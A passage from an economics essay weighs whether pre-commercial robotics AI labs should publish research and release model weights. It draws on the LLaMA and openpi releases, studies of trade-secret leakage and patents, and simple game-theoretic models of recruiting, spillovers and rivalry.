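- **The step before it.** Success here is worth only the $34 million expected from the last step. The company expects 0.5 × 34 − 16 = $1 million, while academics would produce 0.8 × 0.5 × 34 − 10 = $3.6 million.

Control over what researchers work on is generally worth paying for when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the extra pay a researcher would want for work they like less. That value rises as the product gets closer to market, so in the model, research is better done by academics early on and by companies later. This is a reason for a robotics company to give academics its tools while its product is still far off.

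But the model adds up the value of the whole line of research, regardless of who receives it. The company that released the tools gains only if it uses the academics' results at least as well as its rivals do.

### What happened after Meta released LLaMA

A closer comparison for robot weights is LLaMA, the language model that Meta made available to researchers on 24 February 2023. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to test whether the release led to more research. He followed about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models, excluding Meta employees, and compared them with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI.

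The language-model researchers became less active in the first week, probably because they were trying out the new model. Their activity then rose for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi's estimates of the increase range from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

Those numbers probably include effects of other events. People working on language models had more reason to be excited in early 2023 than the comparison group, who worked outside the field. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi reran the analysis using only the days before GPT-4 came out and still found an increase, though a smaller one. He had no data on who used LLaMA, which he says makes causal claims difficult. More activity on GitHub also doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

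Researchers in universities and industry both became more active overall, but the rise in contributions to public code came mainly from academics, and Habibi found no notable change in industry's contributions. Companies may have used the release to improve private projects, in which case Meta couldn't learn from their work.

Releasing a robot model should affect the field more slowly than releasing a language model. Researchers can try twenty ideas in a day with a new language model on a rented computer, but with a new robot model they have to set up the robot, record demonstrations and reset the objects after every attempt.

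Habibi also built a theory of which companies should release their models. A company that releases a model gives up the money it could earn by charging for access, but the model improves faster. This improvement is worth most to a company with many products that can use the model, such as Meta. A small company with few products, such as a start-up, would do better to charge. A company that dominates the market for such products also gains little from releasing its model, because outsiders add little to what it can do by itself. So companies of intermediate size should be the most open.

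Physical Intelligence gave up little revenue by releasing π0 in early 2025 because it had nothing ready to sell. The theory implies that the company should keep its models closed, since it has few applications of its own. The theory becomes more relevant once the company has a service to charge for.

Habibi also mentions older cases in which competitors shared improvements. In the nineteenth century, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of England freely exchanged improvements to blast furnace design. Economists call this "collective invention". It tends to involve small firms that learn by trial and error and can't afford enough trials alone, which describes robotics fairly well. Unlike the ironmakers' designs, however, the industrial robot data that Levine described mostly stays inside the companies that collected it.

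### What is in openpi

Physical Intelligence released the openpi repository on 4 February 2025. It contained the base π0 model and its code, several versions fine-tuned for particular tasks such as folding towels, and π0-FAST, a variant that follows instructions somewhat better but takes four to five times as much computing to run. The company added π0.5, an improved model, that September.

The repository uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including competitors, use, change and sell the software. Meta's first LLaMA licence ruled out commercial use.

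A graduate student who already has a robot could fine-tune these models. According to Physical Intelligence's instructions, a graphics card with a little over 8 GB of memory can run them. Light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of the model, needs about 22.5 GB, which a high-end gaming card has. Full fine-tuning needs more than 70 GB, and so a data-center chip. The company estimates that fine-tuning takes 1 to 20 hours of demonstrations per task.

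Outsiders can use a released model more easily if it runs on a common robot. Physical Intelligence released versions of π0 for two platforms that many labs own: ALOHA, a low-cost pair of arms, and the single-arm setup used to record the DROID dataset. In June 2025 it added instructions for training on all of DROID, which roughly reproduce how it trained one of its own released models. Outsiders can therefore repeat the last stage of training from public data, but not the earlier stage, which used the company's private recordings.

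Within about a day of its release, the repository had 937 stars, which GitHub users click to bookmark a project. A later listing showed 12,406. Stars indicate interest rather than use, but there are also signs of use, including the adaptation of π0.5 to a different robot and Intel's speed tests.

### Outside tests and repairs

Testing robots takes a lot of time. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 900 attempts with each model to distinguish one that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. At two minutes per attempt, that is 30 hours of robot time per model for a single task. Open X-Embodiment reports 3,600 trials across six robots. A company can do this much testing for a few tasks in its own building, but it can't easily recreate the lighting, furniture and worn-out grippers of a hundred other places.

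Before releasing openpi, Physical Intelligence gave it to outside collaborators to try. They ran the DROID versions in places that were new to the model, including the University of Montreal, the University of Washington and KAIST in South Korea. One researcher, Moo Jin Kim, fine-tuned π0 to scoop trail mix ingredients with an ALOHA robot.

The testers were friends of the company who sent in demonstration videos. The videos show that the model can work elsewhere, but they give little evidence of how often it fails. The company thanked 18 of the testers by name, and eight of those names also appear in the author list of Open X-Embodiment. So the earlier project may have helped in an unplanned way, by leaving behind a network of labs willing to test a model.

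More independent tests followed. RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, has its own copy of Physical Intelligence's code for training and evaluating the models. A simulation can't replace a real kitchen, but it gives every model the same test, and Physical Intelligence didn't have to build the benchmark.

Outsiders have also improved the software. Hugging Face prepared a version in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, in time for the launch. Physical Intelligence had written the original in JAX, another framework, and only added its own PyTorch support seven months later.

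Outsiders can also supply hard tests without using the company's weights. In autumn 2025 Benjie Holson, a former colleague of some of the founders, published a list of household tasks he thought would be hard for robots, such as washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Levine told Heater that Physical Intelligence solved almost all of them by collecting some extra data, with no new research. The company got a credible public test for free, and would have done so even if it had never released a model.

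User reports are less informative than the company's own tests. Physical Intelligence warned that some versions of its model are very sensitive to how a robot is set up, so it's hard to tell whether a failure in someone else's lab comes from the model or from a badly placed camera. Users also report on the released model, which may be a year behind the one the company is working on.

### Better robots and trained engineers

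A model that controls robots is worth more when good robots are cheap. Economists call such products complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. This is why a software company might give away a robot design. If several manufacturers build it and compete on price, the company's potential customers can afford more robots, and the company can buy sturdier ones for its own data collection.

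This is especially attractive to Physical Intelligence because its models need very little adjustment for new hardware. Levine told Heater that the model outputs a fixed list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled. For simpler robots, the unused numbers are zeros. The model identifies the robot from the camera images.

Hardware makers have some reason to cooperate without being asked. Trossen Robotics, which sells robot arms, made its arms work with openpi and now advertises that customers can use them to collect data, fine-tune the models and run them. This gives Physical Intelligence another supported robot and gives people more reason to buy Trossen's arms. It makes the arms easier to use with the models but not sturdier, which was the improvement Finn hoped for, and the effect on the quality of robots is still mostly a hope.

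Publishers may also benefit from engineers who have learned to use their models. Physical Intelligence (2026) wants to supply a ready-made layer of intelligence that robot developers build on, as app developers already do with language models. Someone who has fine-tuned π0 knows how to prepare the data and what the model can do, and would need less help to become a customer. The 2025 announcement also invited companies to get in touch about customizing the models, so the release was also a way to find partners.

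But much of this skill, such as recording clean demonstrations and noticing when a robot's camera has moved, is useful with any company's model. An engineer who learned on openpi could switch to a rival's model with little trouble, so Physical Intelligence shares this benefit with its competitors.

### Learning from other people's research

A company can use outside research only if its staff understand it. Economists call this ability "absorptive capacity". Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who are associated with the term, argued that companies do research partly to build it. A paper on a new way to train robot models may be free to read, but a team that has never trained such a model will struggle to judge the method.

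A company gains absorptive capacity by doing research, whether or not it publishes. It can also use others' work without giving them anything directly. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma 3, Google's open four-billion-parameter language model, and added a smaller part that produces the movements. Google offers Gemma to everyone, so Physical Intelligence could have used it even if it had kept all its own work secret.

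Publishing matters more when companies want knowledge that academics share in person. Simeth and Raffo studied 2,512 French manufacturers that did research. Companies that considered direct contact with academics an important source of knowledge published more, while having a collaboration agreement with a university made little difference. They interpret this to mean that academics expect partners to follow academic rules, so publishing is part of what companies must do to gain access. Companies with more scientists may also both publish more and talk to academics more, though Simeth and Raffo accounted for research spending.

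Publishing may also help university researchers choose better problems. Levine told Heater that they may be stuck in a "local optimum", where every small step looks like a step down, although something much better lies further away. They lack the data and robots to work on the most important problems, so they work on ones that industrial-scale models may make irrelevant. Levine said the same thing happened in language research before companies built large models. He sees Physical Intelligence's work as partly a way to show researchers what the problems will look like at the next scale.

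Releasing weights is one of the few ways to get other labs to study a large model's failures, since they can't study a model they don't have. The resulting papers should be more useful to Physical Intelligence than papers on small models trained from scratch, and its staff are well placed to use them.

However, an old model is less useful for this purpose. Levine said the company's biggest problem when it started was getting basic movements to work reliably. By May 2026 it was more concerned with judgment. In a recent test, for example, a robot had washed a plate, dropped it on the floor and put it away without washing it again. Researchers who have only an early model will probably spend their time on the movements.

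## What rivals learn from a publication, and what they do not

The downside of publishing is easy to overstate, because rivals learn a good deal about a company's work even if it publishes nothing. By publishing, the company gives up only the extra lead time that secrecy would have given it. Lead time is how long a company stays ahead before rivals match a result.

Suppose a lab finds a new way to teach robots to fold shirts, and its closest rival would need 15 months to match the result without a paper. If the lab publishes at once, the rival will need only 9 months, so publishing shortens the lab's lead from 15 months to 9. If the lab waits a year before publishing, it loses at most 3 months of its lead, because the rival would have caught up by month 15 anyway.

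A company never sees both what happens if it publishes and what happens if it keeps the work secret, so it has to guess at one of them. Surveys of other industries give some idea of how long secrets last, and a few robot models show how quickly others can match a published method.

### How quickly unpublished work gets out

The best-known estimate of how quickly rivals learn about a firm's technology comes from the economist Edwin Mansfield, who gathered data from 100 American firms for a 1985 article. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail what a new product or process was, and how it worked, within about a year. These figures don't include the time a rival needs to build its own version.

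Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, put similar questions to 423 small and medium-sized Belgian firms that did research. About 65% said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, after 15 months on average. That delay is close to the American figure from three decades earlier, although one might expect the internet to have shortened it. About 46% said that a competitor had imitated one of their products or processes in the past ten years. Imitation took an average of 19 months from the product's launch.

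These averages understate how long secrets last, because they cover only firms that noticed a leak and could date it. Only 82 of the Belgian firms estimated how long a leak took, and firms in trial interviews found the question hard. About a third reported no leak, though some of them may have had leaks they never noticed.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track how research spreads through the US economy. The most common time for knowledge to pass from one company to another was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for the same companies' technology. Companies publish their science and often hide their technology, so the 18-month difference is a rough hint of how much publication speeds up the spread. But science and technology differ in other ways too, and a citation appears only after the citing company has finished some work of its own.

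### People, suppliers and products

Robotics companies can lose secrets when their engineers leave. In June 2025, Tesla sued Jay Li, who had worked on hand sensors for its humanoid robot, Optimus, from August 2022 to September 2024. *Tesla sues ex-Optimus engineer alleging theft of robotic trade secrets* (Hull, 2025) reported Tesla's main claims that Li had copied Optimus files to two personal phones before leaving, founded a company called Proception within a week, and announced working robot hands within five months. Tesla's lawyers wrote that the files had helped the start-up "shortcut the typical development process" (quoted in Teslarati, *Tesla sues former Optimus engineer for stealing trade secrets*).

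The two sides settled and Tesla dropped the case in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *A former Tesla Optimus engineer settled a trade secret lawsuit* (2026), so no court decided whether Tesla's claim was true. By then Proception had raised $11 million and was shipping its first hands. If Tesla was right, a very secretive program lost years of work through one departure. Even if the new hands owed nothing to Tesla's files, Li had spent two years learning what makes a robot hand work, and an employer can't take back that knowledge.

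The law gives companies limited help here. *Vertical Integration, Secrecy, and High-Tech Industries* (Barrera and Waldman, 2019) notes that California firms can't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Physical Intelligence is a California company. A group of departures doesn't prove theft either. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI accusing OpenAI of taking its secrets by hiring its staff, and let xAI amend its complaint. The judge wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies bring such cases partly because they have few other ways to protect their technology (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

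Information can also reach rivals through suppliers. A company that buys a custom part often has to explain its technology to the supplier, which may also work for a rival. In a 2001 lawsuit that Barrera and Waldman cite, DaimlerChrysler alleged that AM General, which it had hired to design and make grilles for its Jeeps, had passed the design to General Motors for the Hummer. In Barrera and Waldman's model, a company will sometimes make a part itself, even at a higher cost, to avoid such leaks. Outside staff can also carry information, and the Belgian firms with more consultants working on their research were more likely to report a leak.

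Some economists think companies control how their knowledge spreads better than the surveys suggest. Fadeev argues that knowledge moves mostly through business relationships, and that firms choose a limited set of suppliers and customers to share it with. If so, a careful company can keep its secrets longer and gives up more by publishing.

Competitors can also buy a product and take it apart. According to Purdue University's *Reverse Engineering* (2026), Jun Oh and Travis Dyer found that firms that rely more on secrecy provoke more reverse engineering, because rivals who can't learn from papers or patents study the product instead. That weakens the case for secrecy in a company that sells robots. A pre-commercial lab has no product to take apart, so it can probably keep a method secret for longer than manufacturers that already sell products. Early publication may therefore shorten the lab's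 lead by more months than the surveys suggest, even if those months are worth little while it has no sales.

### What each kind of release adds

A rival could want six things from a lab, and no single release gives away all of them.

| What a rival could want | How a company gives it away | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that something works | Any release, even a video | A method |
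| The recipe | A paper gives most of it, training code nearly all | Data and computing power |
| A finished model | Weights | The means to build the next one |
| Robot data | The recordings themselves | A way to collect more |
| Robots and test facilities | Hardware designs, in part | Machines, space and staff |
| Tacit knowledge | Hardly any release does; people carry it | The people |

A paper can save a rival months of work by revealing which approach works. Suppose a rival is considering five approaches, only one of which works, and needs four months to test each. If it tries them in random order, it will test three on average before it finds the right one, which takes 12 months. If it learns the right one from a paper, it needs only four months. Most of the saving comes from avoiding dead ends, so a one-page summary would save nearly as much time as the full paper. A video, which doesn't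 reveal the approach, saves much less time. A company that shows its robots to investors and journalists reveals as much as a video would, even if it never publishes.

The recipe saves time on the narrower problem of finding settings that work. A rival that already knows which approach to take still has to solve it, and a failed training run on a large model can waste weeks.

Weights give a rival a usable model but not a way to make a better one. Habibi notes that developers can publish a language model's weights while withholding the data and the full training procedure. A rival may therefore soon be able to offer customers an adapted copy, yet be no closer to the lab's next model. Weights are also worth less once someone else has released an equally good model, and companies seem to act on this. Habibi found that a language model that scored 10 points higher on a 100-point test than the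 best open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open.

A company that released its data would lose little of its lead over a rich rival. The public π0 models were trained on 10,000 hours of recordings, which fifty operators working 40 hours a week could match in five weeks. At an assumed $50 an hour for the operator and the robot, that would cost $500,000, a small sum for a company with a few hundred million dollars. The released recordings would save the rival only a few months of setting up robots and hiring operators. It would gain more from seeing which tasks and situations the first company chose to record, which took that company time to work out. Recordings from robots at work in customers' buildings would be much harder to match.

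A publication doesn't give rivals the robots and test facilities they need to tell whether a change to the model helped. A published design for a robot arm saves a rival some engineering, but the rival still has to build and repair the arms and employ people to run the tests.

The lab also keeps most of its tacit knowledge, such as how to brief a new operator, which recordings to throw away, and how to tell when a training run is about to fail. Some of this would fit in a paper, but researchers leave it out because it seems too obvious or too dull. Rivals get it by hiring the lab's people, so a paper may harm the lab more by helping rivals find its best researchers than by revealing its methods.

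### How fast rivals have matched published recipes

Google DeepMind described RT-2, one of the first vision-language-action models, in July 2023. Its researchers took models trained on web images and text and trained them further on robot recordings. They wrote each movement as a short string of whole numbers, with every position and angle rounded to one of 256 steps, so the model could produce movements the way it produced words. Google published the method and results but not the weights.

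On 13 June 2024, less than 11 months later, Moo Jin Kim and colleagues at several universities and companies released OpenVLA, which represented movements in the same way. They compared it on 29 tasks with RT-2-X, which Google had trained on the pooled data from Open X-Embodiment. OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher, although it had 7 billion parameters and RT-2-X had 55 billion. RT-2-X still did better on some instructions that required knowledge from the web. Newer models have since surpassed both.

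The OpenVLA team needed more than Google's paper. They built on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released, and on 970,000 robot recordings from Open X-Embodiment, which became public in October 2023. They finished eight months later. Training took 64 Nvidia A100 chips about two weeks, or 21,500 chip-hours, which comes to about $43,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The data was therefore the expensive part, and other people had already paid to collect it.

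Finn and Levine were co-authors of both papers, and several Google DeepMind researchers also worked on OpenVLA, so the team could ask people who had built the original what the paper left out. A rival that had only the paper would probably have taken longer, so the 11 months are a better guide to how quickly collaborators can follow a publication than to how quickly competitors can.

In a more recent case, Physical Intelligence published its own recipe in the π0 paper at the end of October 2024. Seven months later, in June 2025, Hugging Face released SmolVLA, which follows the same basic plan on a much smaller scale. SmolVLA has 450 million parameters, while π0 has more than 3 billion, and Hugging Face trained it on fewer than 30,000 recordings that people had shared on its site. Hugging Face fine-tuned both models for three simple tasks, such as stacking and sorting blocks, on a cheap robot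 arm. SmolVLA succeeded about 78% of the time and π0 about 62%.

SmolVLA matched π0 on a small test. Physical Intelligence had designed π0 for other robots and for longer jobs such as folding laundry, and Hugging Face didn't show SmolVLA doing those jobs. Hugging Face's engineers also had π0's code and weights for four of the seven months, so they learned from much more than the paper. Still, a small team built a working model of the same type within a year, using public data.

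Publishing RT-2 and π0 probably shortened their developers' lead by several months in each case, and perhaps by more than a year. By Mansfield's figures, rivals would have needed about a year just to find out how an unpublished system worked, and then more time to build one. Others matched RT-2 in 11 months and π0 in 7, including the time to build, at least on limited tests. The estimate is rough because other labs were already working on similar ideas and might have reached them without help.

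### When rivals use a company's research

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) studies whether a company is hurt when rivals use its research. It covers about 800,000 papers that US companies published between 1980 and 2015. Patents often cite the scientific papers behind an invention, so the study counts citations from a company's own patents as internal use and citations from a rival's patents as spillovers. It gives spillovers more weight the more the two companies' sales overlap.

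Companies published more when they used their own research and less when rivals used it. The detailed figures come from Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), an earlier draft of the same paper, which covers 3,807 listed manufacturers. Those that published averaged 19 papers a year. Each additional citation from a rival's patent was associated with 0.21 fewer papers a year, and each additional citation from the company's own patents with 0.33 more, so about 0.64 of an internal citation offset one from a rival. The ratio was nearly the same, 0.63, when the researchers looked at companies' stock-market value instead of their papers.

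When a field takes off, a company writes more papers and its rivals file more patents, which makes spillovers look harmless. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used differences in research tax credits, which lead rivals to patent more for reasons unrelated to the science. The estimated effect on papers then roughly doubled. Even so, they don't claim to have shown that spillovers cause companies to do less research.

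Each citation also has a small effect, about 1% of an average company's yearly papers, but the effect grows as citations add up. In 1990, companies' patents cited rivals' science about as often as the companies' own, but by 2015 they cited rivals' science twice as often, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). That may help explain why research has become a smaller share of companies' spending on research and development. But the study measured research by papers, not dollars, so some of these companies may have kept doing the research and stopped publishing it.

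In the draft, papers that a company's own patents cited received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies, compared with 0.1 for the rest, so the research most useful to a company is also what outsiders use most. But much of that outside use did little harm. Companies whose papers attracted citations got 8.6 a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting each citation by how closely the citing company competed with them.

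The weights depend on sales, so a company with no sales has no rivals by this measure. That fits Finn's view that a lab without a product has little to fear from competitors. Arora and colleagues therefore can't show what happens when two robotics start-ups with no revenue compete to enter the same market.

### Patents lost and patents blocked

A company can also lose legal protection by publishing. Anything it publishes stops being a trade secret, and patents are only granted for new inventions. In Europe, a company that publishes an invention before applying for a patent generally loses the right to one immediately. In the United States, inventors have a year after their own publication to apply. A company can keep its patent rights by filing first, even a few hours before the paper appears, but robotics researchers often post papers and code as soon as the results are ready, and a lawyer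 may not hear about it in time.

How much a company loses depends on what the patent would have covered. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen found that Belgian firms with more patents for their size were less likely to report imitation. Going from no patents to the average among patenting firms lowered the predicted chance by about 10 percentage points. These firms were no more likely to report leaks, even though a patent has to describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. But in an older American study they cite, rivals had imitated about 60% of patented innovations within four years.

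A patent on a way of training robot models is much harder to enforce than a patent on a robot hand. The owner of a hand patent can fairly easily check for copying by buying a rival's hand and looking inside, but nobody can tell from watching a robot how a company trained it. A lab that sells only software may therefore lose little by giving up patents on its training methods.

A company can also publish to block a rival's patent, as Merck did with its gene data. IBM did this for decades in its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which described inventions that the company wanted to be free to use but didn't think worth patenting. Publication blocks a patent only on what it describes, so a rival can still patent an improvement. The publication must explain the invention well enough for a skilled engineer to use it. A paper with the full method would therefore block far more than a video of a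 robot folding a shirt, but it would also be more useful to a competitor who wanted to copy the method.

Companies that are behind in a patent race can also publish to prolong it, as Rotolo and colleagues describe. A patent office compares an invention with everything already public, and rejects it if the step forward would be obvious to an expert. As a simplified example in made-up units, suppose an invention must be 20 points better than what the public knows to earn a patent. One lab has reached 25 points and is preparing its application, while a second lab has reached only 10. If the second lab publishes its work before the first lab files, the first lab's step shrinks to 15 points, and it must reach 30 to get a patent. The second lab gains time to catch up, but it also shows the first lab everything it has learned so far.

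## Weighing the three effects before and near commercial sale

A lab that publishes can hire more easily and speed up its field, but it gives up part of its lead. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely anyone is to succeed. A small model illustrates how, though all of its numbers are invented and no lab could measure most of them.

### A model with four numbers

Let *p* be the chance that anyone, the lab or a rival, gets general-purpose robots to work before the money runs out. Let *s* be the share of the resulting value that the lab can expect if that happens. The lab's prospects are then worth *p* × *s* of the total value. With a 10% chance of success and a 40% share, they are worth 4% of the total.

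Publishing adds *a* to the chance of success, because the lab hires better people and the field moves faster. It also takes *b* from the lab's share, because rivals catch up sooner. So publishing pays when

(p + a) × (s − b) > p × s

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling p × s leaves a × (s − b) > p × b, which is the same as

a / p > b / (s − b)

The left side is the proportional rise in the chance of success, and the right side is the share the lab loses divided by the share it keeps.

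| | Far from market | Near market |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone succeeds (p) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Added by publishing (a) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Lab's share (s) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share lost by publishing (b) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| a / p | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| b / (s − b) | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Lab's prospects if it keeps quiet | 0.040 | 0.320 |
| Lab's prospects if it publishes | 0.0455 | 0.271 |

Far from market, adding three percentage points to a 10% chance of success makes success 30% more likely, so the lab gains overall even though it gives up an eighth of its share. Near market, adding two percentage points to an 80% chance makes success only 2.5% more likely, while the lab gives up more than a sixth of its share. These figures illustrate Finn's third premise. When the main danger is that nobody solves the problem, *p* is low, and even a small increase in it is worth a lot.

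The near-market column has a smaller *a* and a larger *b*, but the rise in *p* alone would change the answer. If publishing always added 3 points to the chance of success and always reduced share by 5 points, it would be worthwhile only while *p* was below 21%. A company could pass that point years before it had anything to sell. Finn's argument depends on success being unlikely, and being pre-commercial is only a rough sign of that. Physical Intelligence's investors may already think its chances are better than 21%, or they may be betting on a small chance of an enormous market.

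The lab's share could fall by s × a / (p + a) before publishing left it worse off. That is about 9 percentage points far from market and 1 point near it. Even if publishing near market made success certain, the lab's prospects would rise only from 0.320 to 0.330.

### Why a faster field isn't enough

Suppose that, of the 3 points publishing adds far from market, 2 come from better recruiting and 1 from faster progress across the field. Better recruiting alone would justify publishing, since 0.12 × 0.35 = 0.042, which is more than the 0.040 the lab has if it doesn't publish. Faster progress across the field alone would not, since 0.11 × 0.35 = 0.0385.

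This depends on the sizes assumed, because with these numbers publishing has to add a little over 1.4 points to break even. But there is also reason to expect advancing the field to be the weaker motive, since the whole field shares the benefit and most of it goes to other labs. In the example, publishing lowers the lab's own prospects by 0.0015 and raises its rivals' from 0.060 to 0.0715, a net gain for the field.

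The lab would do better to wait for someone else to publish, which economists call free-riding. If a rival's paper raised the chance of success by the same percentage point, the lab would have at least 0.11 × 0.40 = 0.044 without revealing its own research. Every lab can reason the same way, so they may all choose not to publish, even though they would all be better off if they all published.

Recruiting is different because the new people work for the lab that hired them. The model understates this benefit because it treats a better team as raising the chance that anyone succeeds, but if that team solves the problem, its employer will probably keep more than its usual share. Publishing can also lower the wage bill if robotics researchers are like the biologists in Stern's study, who accepted less pay for more science-oriented jobs.

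Some of the people a lab attracts would otherwise have worked for a rival. Hiring them hardly changes *p*, but it moves some of the value from the rival to the lab. If publishing gains the lab *r* points of share this way and loses it *b* points, publishing benefits the lab whenever *r* is larger than *b*, however close the product is to market. Unlike the benefit of a faster field, this benefit doesn't shrink as success becomes likely, but it does shrink when rivals publish too.

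### When rivals can keep each other open

The free-riding problem is clearest with two equal labs. Suppose they would split the whole market, and the chance of success is 10%. Each lab that publishes raises that chance by 1 percentage point and loses 5 percentage points of market share to the other. If both publish, the shifts in share cancel. The table shows one lab's prospects, ignoring recruiting.

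| | Other lab publishes | Other lab keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab publishes** | 0.0600 | 0.0495 |
| **This lab keeps quiet** | 0.0605 | 0.0500 |

The two labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does slightly better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, but if both keep quiet they get 0.0500 each, compared with 0.0600 each if both publish.

The labs can solve this problem if they face it repeatedly. Suppose a new problem of this kind arises every year, and each lab will stop publishing for good if the other one does. A lab that stops publishing gains 0.0005 once and then loses 0.01 in every later year, so it should keep publishing as long as the contest has at least a 5% chance of continuing each year.

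The same arrangement is much harder to keep up near commercial sale. With an 80% chance of success and 7 points of share at stake, a lab that stops publishing gains about 0.052 at once, and still loses only 0.01 a year afterwards. Labs now have reason to keep publishing only if the chance of another round is at least 84%. They are also less likely to expect many more rounds, because customers who have built their operations around one company's robots may not switch.

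Rivals sometimes trade knowledge this way. In *The Sources of Innovation*, Eric von Hippel (1988) found that engineers in at least one industry would quite uniformly share proprietary know-how with people at competing firms. Developing a solution in-house can be slow and expensive, and engineers at firms that make similar products are the most likely to have it already. A 1987 article in *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel* reports active know-how trading networks in the US steel minimill industry and analyses the trading as a prisoner's dilemma.

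A steel engineer who gets bad advice will probably find out soon after trying it. Robotics labs would have more trouble enforcing such a bargain, because a lab can't see what its rival has left out of its papers. Either lab could publish a respectable paper every few months while holding back its best work. Because this cheating is hard to detect, the threat to stop publishing is much weaker than it looks in the example.

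A company can limit the risk by disclosing a little at a time. Blume and Park (2022), in *Quid pro quo*, studied two rivals, each of whom is certain to lose if the other learns the truth. Even then, the rivals can exchange information, because each hopes the other will reciprocate or can learn something from the other's failure to act on what it was told. They generally have to take turns and disclose gradually. A lab that released an older model and waited to see what others released would be doing something similar.

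Whether openness lasts may also depend on what researchers expect of each other. In *Disclosure or secrecy?*, Mukherjee and Stern (2009) model a researcher who gets the same return from keeping a discovery secret whatever later researchers do, but whose return from disclosing it depends partly on later researchers using it. Both openness and secrecy can therefore be stable. Robotics could move from openness to secrecy fairly quickly if a few prominent labs stopped publishing, since the remaining open labs would have less reason to expect others to build on their work in public.

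Publishing is an easier choice for academic scientists because they get credit for every step. Heesen (2017) proves that scientists who want as much credit as possible will share their intermediate results, as long as those results earn enough credit. A robotics company makes most of its money only when it sells a product. Recruiting is its closest equivalent to academic credit, because a good paper helps it hire right away, even if the product is years off.

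### Labs that are behind and labs that are ahead

A lab that is behind does not have less to lose by publishing just because its expected market share is small. The right side of the inequality depends on what fraction of its share a lab gives up, so a lab that expects 5% of the market and loses an eighth of it is in the same position as one that expects 40% and loses an eighth of that. A lab that is behind should be more open only if its rivals would learn little from what it publishes. This is often true of the leaders, who probably know most of it already, but less often true of other labs at its level.

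*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) deals mainly with the effect on rivals. It models an AI race in which each team cares about its distance from its best rival. A team that opens its AI model gains from outside contributors and from a better reputation, which helps it recruit, but its rivals gain too. Opening the model benefits the team if its own gain is larger than the resulting improvement in its best rival's position.

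Suppose the leading lab has 100 points, the second-placed lab has 90, and a weaker lab has 40. If the weaker lab opens its model, it might gain 5 points and the leader 1, which would narrow the gap between them from 60 points to 56. If the leader opens its model, it might also gain 5 points, but the second-placed lab might gain 12, which would cut the leader's advantage from 10 points to 3.

The model also allows for a partial release, which may be the leader's best choice. Suppose the second-placed lab is at 90 and would gain only 4 points from a full release, while a third lab at 80, with more to learn, would gain 20. A full release would leave the leader 5 points ahead of the third lab. If the leader released about 60% of the work, and everyone gained in proportion, it would be at 103 and the other two at roughly 92. Its advantage would grow from 10 points to nearly 11. This supports selective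 disclosure, though a company would need to know its rivals very well to find the right amount.

Somebody always wins in that model, so it doesn't cover the case Finn worries about, where nobody does. It therefore describes a race near the market better than it describes the early years of robotics.

Far from market, even a leader may want to publish. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, and the leader expects 70% of the market if it comes. Its expected share is then 7%. If publishing adds 3 points to the chance of success and lowers the leader's share by only 5 points, because nobody else can use the results yet, its expected share rises to 8.45%. If publishing lowers its share by 20 points, its expected share falls to 6.5%. So the leader has to judge how many rivals are almost able to use its work.

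A simple model in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) suggests why those rivals could gain so much. Suppose a working robot model needs three key ideas, and a large lab has an 80% chance of finding each one in time, while a small lab has a 40% chance. If both work in secret, the large lab has a 51% chance of finding all three and the small lab has a 6% chance, so the large lab is eight times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the chances are 80% and 40%, so the large lab is only twice as likely to succeed.

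Habibi reaches a similar conclusion about a company whose model is better than the best open one. In his theory, the company opens its model if its advantage is below a threshold and otherwise keeps it closed. A company with a large enough advantage would even benefit if the open-source community became less effective, because its customers would then have a worse alternative.

A lab that is behind can also publish to delay a rival's patent. *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) models firms doing this when the rival is close to winning. The tactic lowers *p*, the chance of success in time, but raises the lab's share, whereas publishing usually does the opposite. If *p* fell from 0.80 to 0.75 while the share rose from 5% to 8%, the lab's prospects, the product of the two, would improve from 0.040 to 0.060. The tactic matters less in robot software, where patents are weak.

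Publishing may also change how hard companies work. In a laboratory experiment on patent races, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players put in the most effort when tied and the least when behind. They also invested more after a round in which they had learned from others. If companies behave the same way, a leader whose publications let rivals catch up will face rivals who try harder. That could help a field that might otherwise fail, but hurt a leader that is about to start selling.

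### Does publishing cost more as sales get closer?

The near-market example assumes that the share lost by publishing rises from 5 points to 7. It is reasonable to expect a rise because more companies can turn a published result into a product once robots are cheaper and more engineers know how to adapt a model. A competitor can also download a company's current model and offer it to the same customers within weeks, whereas a model released three years before anyone is buying will probably be obsolete by the time sales begin.

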